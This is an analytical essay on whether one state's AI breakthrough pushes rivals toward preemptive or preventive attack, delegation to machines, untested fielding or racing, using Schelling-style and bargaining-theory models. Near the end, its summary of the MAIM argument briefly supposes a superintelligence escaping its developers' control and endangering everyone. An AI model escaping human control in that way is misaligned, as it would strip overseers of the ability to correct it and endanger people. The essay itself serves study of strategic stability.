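# Speed and stability in AI-accelerated warfare: does one side's breakthrough force the other to act quickly?

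## What a breakthrough is, and four ways of acting quickly

The stability of a military rivalry depends partly on how much time each side thinks it has. Strategists took up this problem in earnest in the 1950s, when long-range missiles cut the warning of a nuclear attack to about half an hour, and artificial intelligence (AI) has revived it. AI software shortens the time that armed forces need to find a target, choose a response and carry it out. An advance in AI might also shift the balance of power between states within a few years, whereas shifts caused by industrial growth used to take decades. Either could push a government into acting before it has had time to think, and between nuclear-armed states a hasty act could kill a great many people. Scholars disagree about whether an advance by one state does push its rivals to act hastily.

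Suppose intelligence officers in state A report that state B has a new AI system that finds mobile missile launchers in satellite images far faster than any team of analysts. The officers do not know how well it works outside B's laboratories, or whether B's forces have begun to use it. A's leaders ask how long they have to respond. With ten years, they could study the system, copy it or buy decoys, but with six weeks they may feel they must act now, and the steps a government can take that quickly are generally more dangerous than those it can take over a decade.

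A breakthrough is an AI advance that a rival believes will soon change who would win a war or a crisis. The definition rests on belief because A may panic even if B's system is a failure. Karl Mueller of RAND, an American research organisation, takes a similar view in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). He writes that the true rate of progress matters less for deterrence and stability than what decision-makers believe about it.

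### Four hasty responses

A's leaders could attack. Besides missiles and bombers, Mueller lists cyberattack, sabotage, assassination and coercive threats as possible means, and laboratories, chip factories, power stations and researchers as possible targets. Some of these attacks would cost little and be easy to deny, which makes them harder to deter than an air raid.

They could also delegate, which means letting a machine take a military decision that a person used to take, such as whether to fire at an approaching aircraft. The attraction is speed, since a human check takes seconds or minutes and the enemy may skip it. Delegation can happen without anyone ordering it. Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), an editorial by Daryl Kimball, warns of automation bias, the tendency of people under stress to trust a machine's analysis over their own judgment. A commander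 who approves every option on a list drawn up by software keeps formal authority but may exercise very little of it.

A third possibility is to field a system before testing it properly. In operational testing, a weapon's intended users try it in realistic conditions before it is fully fielded. This takes time, and a government in a hurry can shorten the trials, run them while troops are already receiving the weapon, or skip them. Faults that testing would have caught can then appear later, perhaps in the middle of a crisis. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that commercial rivalry already leads AI companies to cut corners on safety. Armed forces have different incentives and rules, so they may not do the same.

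Finally, A could race. The best-known goal of such a race is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) say a state races to AGI if the aim of getting there before others mainly drives its actions on advanced AI. A racing state avoids anything that would slow its own developers and tries to slow its competitors. Heavy investment alone does not meet this fairly strict definition, and they did not think in 2025 that a race to AGI had begun.

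Evidence about one of these responses seldom applies to the others. A historian of surprise attacks can say a good deal about bombing but almost nothing about test schedules. A government that would never bomb a data centre may still cut a two-year trial to six months. The responses also differ in time scale, since leaders might decide on an attack in an afternoon, whereas a race goes on for years. One response may also replace another, because a state that expects to catch up by racing has less reason to attack.

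A also doesn't have to hurry at all. Mueller suggests that China's leaders might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, expecting to copy the technology and put it to better use. In that case, an attack would destroy the research they hoped to steal. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the United States to focus on resilience, so that it could withstand a rival's sudden advance at any time.

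### Three kinds of breakthrough

How long A has to act depends on what kind of breakthrough B has made. The most ordinary kind is faster decisions on the battlefield. Software sorts the output of drones, satellites and radars, ranks the targets and proposes responses, so that a commander can act before the enemy reacts. According to Arms Control Today, the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are all adding such tools to their conventional forces and nuclear command systems, in pursuit of what the Pentagon calls "decision advantage".

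New software can reach a headquarters overnight, but a military advantage takes longer to develop. James Fearon, a political scientist writing in Kreps and colleagues, points out that turning an idea into a working military capability takes factories, production processes, exercises and thousands of small decisions by people who want different things. He doesn't estimate the delay, but months or years seems a fair reading. The lead then lasts until the enemy copies the tool or learns to fight around it, and it can matter a good deal in the meantime. Early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and helped Ukraine delay the Russian advance. Fearon expects AI to bring gains of roughly this sort. He also guesses that better targeting would favour the defender, since attackers have to cross open ground and expose themselves. If he is right, faster decisions give a state less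 reason to attack first than one might suppose.

Other tools find an enemy's forces or stop them from working. Advantages in cyberattack and sensing develop on quite different timetables. An advantage in cyberattack can arrive without warning, because the victim may not notice the intrusion. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes a state that enters a confrontation unaware that its rival has already compromised its systems. But the effect tends to fade. Fearon thinks an attack on command and communications would disable them only temporarily, so an attacker who wanted to remove a rival's nuclear forces permanently would have to follow up with physical strikes or overthrow the government. Code that wrecks the weapons themselves, as Stuxnet damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, might do longer-lasting harm, though he expects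 the victim to rebuild then too. An attacker can also use a software flaw only until somebody repairs it.

Sensing advances more slowly, because tracking submarines or truck-mounted missiles takes sensors in orbit and in the sea as well as software to interpret their data, and the other side can respond with decoys, movement and concealment. Nuclear planners worry most that these AI tools might make counterforce succeed, meaning an attack on the enemy's nuclear weapons and the systems that command them.

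Estimates vary most widely for AGI. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts that put the chance of AI outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047 at 50%. They add that forecasts have shortened quickly since then, with many people now expecting AGI within a decade and a few maintaining that it has arrived. The advantage might then grow very quickly through an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI research, the research yields better systems, and the cycle repeats. More than half of those surveyed saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI overtaking people at most tasks. Mueller is more cautious. He does not expect AGI before the 2030s, and he assumes that armies, economies and governments would then need more than a few years to absorb it.

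People disagree just as much about how long such a lead would last. Those who favour racing, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct their view, believe that AGI would bring a "decisive strategic advantage", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. A lead that large could be permanent. Others reply that spies would soon steal the technology, or that rivals would find countermeasures. The lead's duration matters because a first-mover advantage, meaning what a state gains by striking or by having a technology before its rival, is worth a gamble only if it is large and durable. Frelinger and Mueller trace the danger of an all-out race to the expectation of a large and durable advantage.

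Which government is under pressure to act quickly also depends on how long the advantage will last. If B's advantage will soon fade, B faces what strategists call use-it-or-lose-it pressure, the incentive to use a weapon or an advantage before the enemy destroys it or it fades with time. If B's advantage will grow and last, the pressure is on A, which can see its position getting worse every year.

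### Preemption, prevention and stability

A state makes a preemptive attack because it thinks the other side is about to strike. The usual example is Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967, which opened the Six-Day War. A state makes a preventive attack because it expects the enemy to be stronger later, though the enemy may have no plan to strike. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 was preventive, since Iraq had no nuclear weapon and Israel wanted to keep it from building one. Legally, a preemptive attack can count as self-defence, but a preventive one usually cannot.

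If A attacked B's missile bases as B's crews prepared to launch, the attack would be preemptive. An attack on B's data centres when B was not preparing to strike would be preventive, and Mueller considers this the path to war most relevant to AGI. It arises from a commitment problem, in which a state cannot bind itself not to exploit the power it will have later. B may sincerely promise never to use AGI to dominate A, but nothing obliges B's next government to keep the promise. Under one proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), rivals would deter a bid for dominance by threatening to sabotage it.

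The state that is ahead also has a motive to attack. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios for preventive war and judged the probability low in absolute terms, but they thought war to preserve a monopoly on AGI was relatively more likely than war to prevent one. If they are right, B's leaders need to be watched at least as closely as A's.

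Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first in a crisis. If two neighbouring countries each keep all their bombers on a single open airfield, whichever strikes first destroys the other's air force. Both know this, so a false alarm could start a war that neither wants. If both scatter their aircraft among hardened shelters, striking first gains little, and a false alarm can pass without starting a war.

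Arms-race stability is a condition in which neither side gains by rushing to build or field new weapons. Missile defence can weaken it. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited such defences. In Fearon's account, Russian worries about American interceptors appear to have contributed to Russia's work on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile defence can stop. A weapon like Poseidon may improve stability in a crisis by making a first strike against Russia less tempting, while weakening arms-race stability by giving the United States a reason to build something new.

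### Why a secure second strike buys time

A state has a secure second strike when its nuclear forces can still retaliate devastatingly after absorbing an attack. The standard means are submarines at sea, missiles on trucks, and bombers that can disperse or stay in the air. The logic goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling, who observed that nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army.

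Fearon, in Kreps and colleagues, uses North Korea as an example. It has fewer than half as many people as South Korea, about a fourteenth as many as the United States and about a fiftieth as many as China, and all three have far larger economies. Before 1945, a country like this would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless it had another great power as an ally. Today its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion, even though the United States has thousands more warheads, as long as enough of North Korea's own would survive a first strike.

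A state in this position has little need to hurry, whether the danger is a sudden attack or a slow decline. If its leaders receive an ambiguous warning, they can wait to find out whether it is real, because their weapons would survive an attack. They can also tolerate a rival's economy or conventional army pulling ahead, because the rival still could not conquer the state without suffering more damage than it would accept. If A's leaders have such a force and trust it, they can conclude that they have enough time to wait.

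Much depends on that trust, and B's satellite tool is aimed at the launchers that A relies on. Rendall and colleagues note that even unjustified fears of a first strike might make states quick to attack in a crisis. Fearon doubts that AI could make a disarming strike reliable, but he still sees danger between nuclear powers. He compares a crisis between them to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more may outbid the side with the better army. Most states have no nuclear weapons, and even for those that do, nuclear retaliation is a poor answer to small or deniable attacks. Mueller thinks it certain that nobody would consider a nuclear response to some attacks on AI facilities.

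### Evidence without a precedent

As far as the public record shows, no state has yet gone to war over an AI breakthrough. That may mean the danger is small, or only that no advance has frightened a rival enough. Rendall and colleagues suspect that officials with no experience of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, will tend to dismiss it as science fiction. Their disbelief would make a preventive war less likely for now, but we could infer little from it about how they would behave once they believed in superintelligence.

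Any answer therefore has to rest on indirect evidence. Formal models can show when haste would be rational, given assumptions about what leaders want and know. Engineers can estimate whether a submarine would stay hidden, but Fearon warns that nobody can rehearse a disarming strike in the real world, so its chances of success remain uncertain even with good simulations. Historical cases involve real decisions by frightened governments, though about other technologies, most of them slower than software. In crisis games, officials and experts face the relevant technology but know that nobody will die. Accidents with fast automated systems and test records of new weapons come from real operations, mostly in less extreme conditions than a nuclear crisis. Governments' reactions to the AI advances of 2025 and 2026 are the closest thing to direct observation, but they are recent, few and partly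 secret.

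## Game theory: the fear of being struck first

Thomas Schelling used the example of a burglar to explain the danger of surprise attack. A householder hears a noise at night, takes a gun downstairs and meets an intruder who also has a gun. Both would prefer the intruder to leave quietly. But each may fear that the other is about to shoot, and may realise that the other has the same fear and so might shoot first. One could kill the other in self-defence even though neither wanted a fight.

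In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), a RAND paper that became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published 1960), Schelling asked whether two governments could arrive at war by careful calculation as well as by panic. Each side may have only a slight temptation to strike, too weak to cause a war on its own. But each must also allow for the possibility that the other is tempted to strike, and that the other fears being struck first.

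### The threshold for striking

Suppose states A and B can each wait or strike in a crisis. If both wait, each scores 0. A state that strikes while the other waits destroys most of the enemy's weapons but suffers some retaliation, and scores −20. The state that waited scores −100. If both strike at about the same time, each scores −60. The numbers are invented, and only their relative size matters.

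Even a successful surprise attack is worse than peace here, so A's leaders would wait if they were sure that B would wait, but they are not sure. Let p be the probability they assign to B striking.

A's expected score from waiting = (1 − p) × 0 + p × (−100) = −100p

A's expected score from striking = (1 − p) × (−20) + p × (−60) = −20 − 40p

Striking is better when −20 − 40p is greater than −100p, which simplifies to 60p > 20, or p > 1/3. Leaders with the same preferences would therefore wait if they put the chance of an attack at 30% but strike if they put it at 40%.

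Suppose AI tools let a striker find and destroy more of the enemy's weapons in one attack, so that striking first scores −5 instead of −20 if the enemy was not going to attack. The expected score from striking becomes −5 − 55p, and striking is better than waiting once 45p > 5, or p > 1/9. Leaders who see a 15% chance of being attacked would have waited before, but now they would start a war.

With secure second strikes on both sides, a state that strikes first scores −95, because the enemy's surviving weapons still devastate it. A state that is attacked scores −100 whether or not it has also struck. If p is the probability of an enemy attack, striking has an expected score of −95 − 5p and waiting has one of −100p. Striking is better only if p is above 1, which is impossible, so even leaders certain of an attack would gain nothing by striking first.

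| Case | Strike while the other waits | Wait while the other strikes | Both strike | Striking pays if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | −20 | −100 | −60 | 1/3 |
| AI makes striking first cheaper | −5 | −100 | −60 | 1/9 |
| Secure second strikes on both sides | −95 | −100 | −100 | never |

Schelling's own formula compares two possible mistakes: attacking a rival that would have waited, and waiting for a rival that attacks. Striking is the better choice when the odds that the rival attacks, p/(1 − p), exceed the loss from attacking wrongly divided by the loss from waiting wrongly. In the starting case, attacking wrongly loses 20 and waiting wrongly loses 40, the difference between −60 and −100. The threshold is therefore odds of 20 to 40, or a probability of 1/3.

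A's loss from mistakenly attacking depends mostly on how many of B's weapons would survive, while its loss from mistakenly waiting depends mostly on how many of its own would. A can therefore make waiting safer without B's help. If A hid its launchers so well that waiting through an attack scored −65, only 5 worse than if both struck, its threshold would rise from 1/3 to 4/5, even if B's weapons were as exposed as before.

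Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, expect autonomous weapons to lower the threshold for attacking. Once switched on, these weapons select and attack targets without further human involvement. They put no soldiers at risk, some could be cheap enough to throw away, and a swarm of small drones attacking from many directions would be hard to stop. In their view, these features together give a state a strong incentive to attack first. Swarms might also threaten missile launchers, antennas and command posts. Altmann and Sauer think the mere possibility of such attacks would make nuclear-armed rivals more nervous.

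### How one side's advance affects both

Daniel Ellsberg, an economist at RAND, called the threshold the "critical risk". His version of the game, in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960), is simpler because it assumes that a state choosing to strike always succeeds in striking first. He used it to examine a proposal to put American missiles on fixed, unprotected sites in Europe. Ellsberg pointed out that these missiles would not necessarily strengthen deterrence. A Soviet surprise attack could destroy them on the ground, so they would add little to American retaliation, but they would do great damage if the United States fired first.

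Soviet leaders would thus lose more if they waited and the United States attacked, so their critical risk would fall. The American critical risk would also fall, because striking first would have become more rewarding. Soviet leaders could see this and would have more reason to expect an American attack.

B's tool for finding missile launchers could have the same effect as the missiles in Europe. It lowers B's threshold by making B's attack more effective. If it also lowers A's score for waiting while B strikes from −100 to −120, A's threshold falls from 1/3 to 1/4. A's leaders now have more reason to strike early, even though A has gained no weapon and learned nothing new about B's intentions. Whether AI could expose real nuclear forces in this way is a technical question outside the game.

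### Does fear feed on itself?

Schelling found that calculating players who understand each other's position do not fall into a spiral in which A's fear raises B's, B's raises A's, and a small danger grows into a large one. He gave each player a fixed, publicly known chance of attacking when it should not, whether through accident or irrationality. Peace was worth 1 to each player, a successful surprise attack 0.5, simultaneous attack 0, and waiting while the other attacked −0.5.

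When each player had a 20% chance of attacking irrationally, both waited. When one player's chance was 80% and the other's was 20%, both attacked at once. The safer player struck in self-defence, and the more dangerous player, foreseeing this, struck as well. Below a critical level of 50%, the only risk of war came from accident and irrationality, but above it war was certain. Further rounds of reasoning about what the other player was thinking made no difference. If governments behave like this, a series of AI advances might have no visible effect on a rivalry until one advance pushed a state past its threshold.

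A first-strike advantage does not make war inevitable in such a game. In the starting case above, if each state expects the other to wait, striking would lower its score from 0 to −20, so neither strikes. If each expects an attack, striking gives −60 instead of −100, so both strike, and either expectation is therefore self-fulfilling. In *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age* (1989), the political scientist Robert Powell analysed games that remain completely stable although striking first brings an advantage, and identified four general conditions that together guarantee this stability. He concluded that strategists had focused too narrowly on first-strike advantages, since stability depends on how these advantages interact with several other factors.

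Powell's result is a serious objection to any argument that goes directly from "AI helps the attacker" to "war". Real governments also have more than two choices. They can concede a point, send an envoy or move their forces away from a border, which may partly explain why preemptive wars have been rare. But Powell assumes that states are rational, and Schelling could produce the spiral once he dropped that assumption. If the householder's chance of firing rises with his nervousness, and his nervousness rises with the burglar's, the two can frighten each other into shooting. A government whose members vote may behave like a nervous individual even if every member is rational, because the result of the vote depends partly on who happens to be present.

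Racing to build AGI differs from the first-strike game. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the payoffs as supporters of a race see them, though they reject this picture of AGI themselves. A state scores 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither state races, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. On these payoffs, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does, so no assurance from the rival would change its decision. In the first-strike game, a state prefers to wait if it trusts its rival to wait. A hotline or an inspection can therefore prevent a preemptive attack even if it would do nothing to stop a race.

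Instability may even keep some crises from starting. Trager (2024), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, built a formal model in which an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons greatly reduces the probability of conventional war. States that know a border clash could end in a nuclear strike have good reason to avoid the clash. By this argument, an AI breakthrough might make crises rarer but more dangerous. Crises would become rarer only if leaders recognised the danger beforehand, and they may not if the breakthrough is secret.

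### Less time to decide

Speed is a separate problem from first-strike advantage. Faster missiles would shorten the warning of an attack, but they wouldn't help the attacker much against well-hidden submarines. Shorter warning still matters because it leaves less time to find out whether an alarm is real.

Schelling's example was a radar that might mistake an attacking plane for a seagull, or a seagull for a plane. With a given system, commanders can miss fewer attacks only by accepting more false alarms. If they fear an attack, they will demand less evidence before responding. That makes a mistaken attack on the rival more likely, so the rival's commanders also demand less evidence, and the first side lowers its standard again. Schelling found this spiral without assuming that anyone panics. It may level off or keep growing, depending on how strongly each side reacts.

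Even where this mutual fear settles, both sides are worse off than if they had agreed to demand more evidence before attacking. In the symmetrical version of the model, two states might do best with no warning systems at all, provided that a successful surprise attack was worth no more to them than peace. A milder agreement would be hard to enforce, because an inspector can count radars but cannot observe how much evidence a commander will demand next year. Software makes enforcement harder still. Altmann and Sauer observe that a remotely controlled weapon and an autonomous one may look identical from outside, and that the difference may be a single setting that somebody could change minutes after an inspection.

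More time eases the trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms because it allows a second check. Suppose A's leaders believe, on a tense night, that there is a 1 in 500 chance that B will attack. Their warning system detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1% of quiet nights. If the alarm sounds, the chance that it is real is only about 17%, because quiet nights are far more common than attacks. With more time, the leaders can check a second sensor that is equally accurate and fully independent. The chance of an attack falls to about 0.2% if that sensor finds nothing and rises to about 95% if it also reports an attack.

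Without that time, they must decide at 17%. They wait if the threshold is 1/3 but strike if it is 1/9, and about five times in six that strike starts a war over a false alarm. If both sides have secure second strikes, they can wait even at 95%. Lost time therefore does the most harm where striking first already brings a large advantage. The calculation also overstates the value of the second check, because an AI model that processes data from both sensors may make the same mistake with each.

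Altmann and Sauer describe the extreme case, in which two hostile swarms operate close together during a crisis and their software has a split second to respond to signs of attack. The software might mistake glinting sunlight for a rocket flame and fire before the enemy can destroy the swarm. During the Cold War, people had time to double-check warnings of nuclear attack and catch false ones, because missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and bombers took hours. No army can test in advance how its software will interact with an enemy's, because the enemy's is secret. Altmann and Sauer give the example of two booksellers' pricing programs on Amazon, which reacted to each other in 2011 until an out-of-print biology textbook was priced at $23.7 million, and one seller eventually noticed and stepped in. Stock exchanges have automatic halts for such episodes, but no authority above two states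 can halt their armies.

The United Nations University describes a similar loop between warning systems, in which one side's AI predicts an attack, its forces move into a defensive stance, and the other side's AI interprets the stance as preparation for war. Such arguments show that runaway interaction is possible, but give little indication of how likely it is. Altmann and Sauer had no autonomous weapons in service to study in 2017, and both belong to a group that campaigns for robot arms control. They also concede that the mechanism requires autonomous weapons on both sides. If only B had swarms, the machines could not trigger each other, though A would have a strong reason to acquire some.

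AI can also give leaders more time to decide. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, warn that the need to fight at machine speed could cause unintended escalation, especially if operators trust the machine too much. But they also think that well-used automation could make nuclear operations more reliable and give leaders extra time in a crisis. Software that sorts radar data in two seconds instead of two minutes leaves nearly two more minutes for human judgment. Leaders can keep those minutes or promise their generals a faster response. Schelling noted that some improvements in warning could backfire by leading each side to accept more false alarms.

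### Why hand over the decision in advance

If an attack would arrive before anyone could assess it, requiring a human decision means waiting until after the attack to decide whether to respond. A government unwilling to wait has to delegate the decision beforehand, by programming a machine with what evidence should trigger a response.

The starting case can show when delegation is better than human review. Suppose human review catches nine false alarms in ten but is so slow that the state always waits through a real attack and scores −100. With a machine authorized to fire, the state responds to a real attack in time and scores −60, but it also acts on every false alarm and scores −20 each time. Let r be the chance of a real attack and f the chance of a false alarm. Delegation raises the expected score by 40r in real attacks and lowers it by 18f in false alarms, since human review would have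 cut the average loss per false alarm from 20 to 2. Delegation is therefore better when r is greater than 0.45f, or when real attacks are more than 45% as common as false alarms.

A warship under missile fire can easily meet that condition, especially since responding to a false alarm may waste only an interceptor. Navies and armies already have defensive systems that can engage incoming missiles or mortar shells without a human decision. Nuclear warning is at the opposite extreme, since every alarm so far has been false. But if AI cuts the loss from striking first to 5, the condition loosens to roughly r > 0.11f. With secure second strikes, the state scores −100 in a real attack however fast it responds, so delegation doesn't reduce its loss.

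The political scientist Michael Horowitz studied these pressures in *When Speed Kills* (2019), using deterrence research and examples from military history. According to GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, he focused on how autonomous weapons speed up operations and reduce human control over choices in battle.

At a 2018 seminar at the NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear security, Horowitz argued that a country fighting at machine speed may win faster but may also lose faster. The fear of a quick defeat could lead nuclear-armed states to automate their ability to strike first. According to Sullivan's *NTI Seminar*, he thought states with a less secure second strike were more likely to automate. The arithmetic above supports this. Rendall and colleagues suggest that automated nuclear decisions might also appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, citing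 the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent.

Delegation can also spread between rivals, because one side's faster machines leave the other less time for human review. Even a government content with its own procedures may then have to reconsider them. Robert Work, then the American deputy secretary of defense, said in 2016 that the United States would delegate authority only for things faster than human reactions, such as cyber or electronic warfare. Altmann and Sauer quote his doubt about whether this limit could last against a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are". The American think tank CNAS (2018) noted that Chinese military academics had speculated about a "battlefield singularity", a point at which combat moves too fast for people to direct.

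Nobody has shown that this process must run to its end. In the later *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), Horowitz lists speed as a danger alongside machine miscalculation, accidents and the bypassing of human barriers to escalation. He adds that the link between AI and stability may change as armed forces gain experience.

### Raising the threshold again

Schelling's remedy was to protect the weapons that would retaliate. Two hundred bombers that are safe from attack may be worth as much as two thousand that each have a 10% chance of surviving. Ellsberg favoured standard protections, such as missile submarines, because they improve retaliation without adding much to a first strike.

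A state may even gain by limiting its own ability to surprise its enemy, or by paying to improve its enemy's warning system. Schelling compared rivals to distrustful business partners who keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy him one. Similarly, B might show A that its satellite tool misses most of A's launchers. That would calm A's leaders, but it would also teach them how to hide the launchers the tool does find, so B's generals would probably object.

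These remedies address much of the worry about AI and first strikes, if states have time to apply them. Building submarines takes years. Some measures, such as dispersing launchers or setting out decoys, are quicker, but a government that starts moving missiles during a crisis may appear to be preparing to fire them. A new sensing tool could therefore lower thresholds before the targeted state could raise them, and the danger would be greatest during that interval.

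All these calculations set the value of peace at zero. Ellsberg noted that deterrence could weaken if that value fell, for example after losses in a limited war or a decline in prestige. Suppose A's leaders believe that B's lead in AI will leave them permanently weaker, and they now rate peace at −15. Striking while B waits is still worth −20 to them, so a mistaken attack leaves them only 5 worse off than peace would. Their threshold drops from 1/3 to 1/9, the same drop a much better first strike could produce, although neither side's weapons have changed.

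## Bargaining theory: attacking before a rival pulls ahead

A rising state would usually rather buy off a weakening rival than fight it. Bargaining theory explains why it sometimes cannot.

James Fearon set out the argument in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys lives and wealth, so two states that could foresee how a war would end should both prefer to reach a similar division without fighting. Suppose A and B both claim a province worth 10, and each has an even chance of winning a war that would cost each of them 1. Each can then expect 4 from fighting, so any peaceful division that gives both more than 4 is better for both. Fearon asked why rational leaders might still fail to reach such a deal. One reason is secrecy, since leaders who exaggerate their strength to get better terms can misjudge each other. Another is the commitment problem, which can cause a war even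 between states that know everything about each other.

Suppose B expects an AI breakthrough next year. This year B would gladly promise A half of the disputed province permanently to avoid a war. Next year B will be strong enough to demand most of it back, and no court can force B to keep its promise. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites Robert Powell's 2006 work as the standard example of how such a shift in power can turn bargaining into war even when both sides have complete information.

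A may attack even if it does not expect an invasion. Game Theory 101's *Preventive War* explains that the two states will settle peacefully once power has shifted, because fighting would still harm both, but the terms may be very bad for the weaker one. A declining state attacks if it prefers a destructive war with good prospects now to peace on bad terms later.

### When attacking now pays

Suppose the province yields 1 a year to whoever holds it, and each year's yield counts for 90% as much as the previous year's (a discount factor of 0.9). Holding the province forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, or 10 in total. A has an even chance of winning it in a war now, and fighting reduces A's payoff by 1.

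A's value of war now = 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4

If A waits, B gets its breakthrough and A's chance of winning a later war becomes q. Today B can concede at most the whole of this year's yield, worth 1. Next year B concedes only what A could get by fighting, 10q − 1, or nothing if that is negative.

A's value of waiting, at most = 1 + 0.9 × (10q − 1) = 0.1 + 9q

A does better by fighting now if 4 is greater than 0.1 + 9q, which means q is below about 0.43. A fall in A's chances from 50% to 42% would therefore be enough to start a war. Such a small fall is enough because B can hand over only one year's yield before the balance shifts, and nine-tenths of the province's value lies in later years.

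| Cost of war to A | A's chance of winning after the breakthrough | War now | Waiting, at most | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4 | 1.9 | attack |
| 1 | 45% | 4 | 4.15 | wait |
| 3 | 20% | 2 | 1 | attack |
| 10 | any | −5 | 1 | wait |

The last row is the nuclear case, in which B has a secure second strike and a war costs A as much as the whole province is worth. Attacking is then never worthwhile for A, however far its chances would fall. In this example, attacking stops being worthwhile once the cost reaches 4. Below that level, the cost makes little difference. Raising it from 1 to 3 lowers the threshold for q only from 0.43 to 0.41, because a costlier war also weakens A's bargaining position next year.

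One assumption is that B concedes everything it can today, which makes waiting as attractive as possible for A. Another is that B concedes only the bare minimum after its breakthrough. If B stayed generous instead, A would have less reason to attack. B could also hand over something more lasting than a year's yield, such as the new technology itself, so that A's chances of winning a war would fall less.

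### Sudden and gradual shifts

The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. Suppose A's chance of winning drops from 50% to 20% over ten years, by three percentage points a year. In the first year, war is worth 4 to A. If A waits, war next year will be worth 3.7, or 3.33 when discounted to today. B can make up the difference by giving A 0.67 of this year's yield, so A has no reason to attack. Similar deals work in every later year, and B has to concede less as A weakens. The same drop in a single year would cause a war, because B would need to concede more than a whole year's yield to prevent it.

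Uncertainty also weakens the case for attacking. If A's leaders are unsure whether B's project will cut their chances to 20% or leave them at 50%, they should attack only if they think the breakthrough is more than about 22% likely. At 15% they would wait, even though they would attack if they were sure the breakthrough was coming. The risk of war therefore depends partly on whether AI progress is sudden and visible.

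### Who would attack, and why

Zachary Burdette and Demelash approached the problem from the political side. They took rapid progress towards AGI as given and asked what would then tempt a state to attack. RAND later published a version as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, which Jack Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, his newsletter on AI research, quotes at some length. It names four variables:

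- the kind of shift in power that leaders expect
- how well the various means of prevention would work
- what those means would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, either as a war or as excessive demands once the rival is stronger

These variables correspond fairly closely to the province example. The expected shift determines q and how soon A's chances fall to it. The cost of prevention is the cost of the war. The fourth variable bears on the assumption that B will later demand as much as it can from A, which A's leaders might not expect of a friendly state. Britain, for example, has little reason to bomb an American data centre, however capable the AI inside it. The province example leaves out the second variable because it assumes that winning the war settles the dispute permanently, whereas an attack on an AI project might only delay the project.

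Burdette and Demelash found the danger of a preventive attack greatest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, and expect these to come quickly and last. Leaders would also have to believe that force could stop the shift in power without causing a general war. If they believed all this, they might risk an attack. Slow adoption by armies and companies would reduce the danger, because a state that is behind would expect to have time to catch up.

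So many conditions rarely hold at once, which helps explain the overall finding of a low probability of war. They also create a dilemma for anyone who advises governments. Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, notes that telling leaders how powerful AGI might become could make them more willing to attack, while not telling them would leave them unprepared. He thinks the future of conflict over AI probably depends on whether leaders come to believe in AGI.

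The other main finding is that states are relatively more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A state with a monopoly is ahead, but it would lose that position if its rival caught up, so it too is a declining state. Suppose B has made its breakthrough and has an 80% chance of winning a war now, but expects this to fall to 50% once A has copied the technology. If war costs B 1, fighting now is worth 7 to it and waiting is worth at most 4.6. B would attack even if the war cost it 6, whereas A, with an even chance of winning, would not attack at a cost of 4 or more. The state with better odds can tolerate a costlier war because it has more to win. B would also know from experience what AGI can do, while A would be acting on a forecast.

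This reasoning illustrates the finding, but Burdette and Demelash may have reached the finding on other grounds. They had no case of AGI to study, so they worked from scenarios and from theory about earlier shifts in power. Their "low" is a judgment about politics that could change if leaders' beliefs changed.

### Threatening sabotage

So far the breakthrough has been something that simply happens to both states. In reality B chooses to pursue it, and might stop if it expected A to respond with force. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, built the idea of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, on this possibility. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

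1. A state that develops superintelligence alone threatens the survival of all the others. If it keeps control of the system, it may be able to dominate them. If it loses control, the system may endanger everyone.
2. Its rivals will therefore not wait to find out. They will spy on the project and act if it seems likely to succeed.
3. They have the means to do so. They could secretly corrupt a training run, the long computation that produces an AI model, or physically damage a data centre.
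4. Each state can foresee such a response, so none makes an open bid for dominance.

Hendrycks and colleagues compare mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which each superpower could still retaliate after a nuclear attack. They believe that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, and that it could be stable if governments told each other in advance how they would escalate, kept AI facilities far from cities and let rivals see more of what happens inside data centres.

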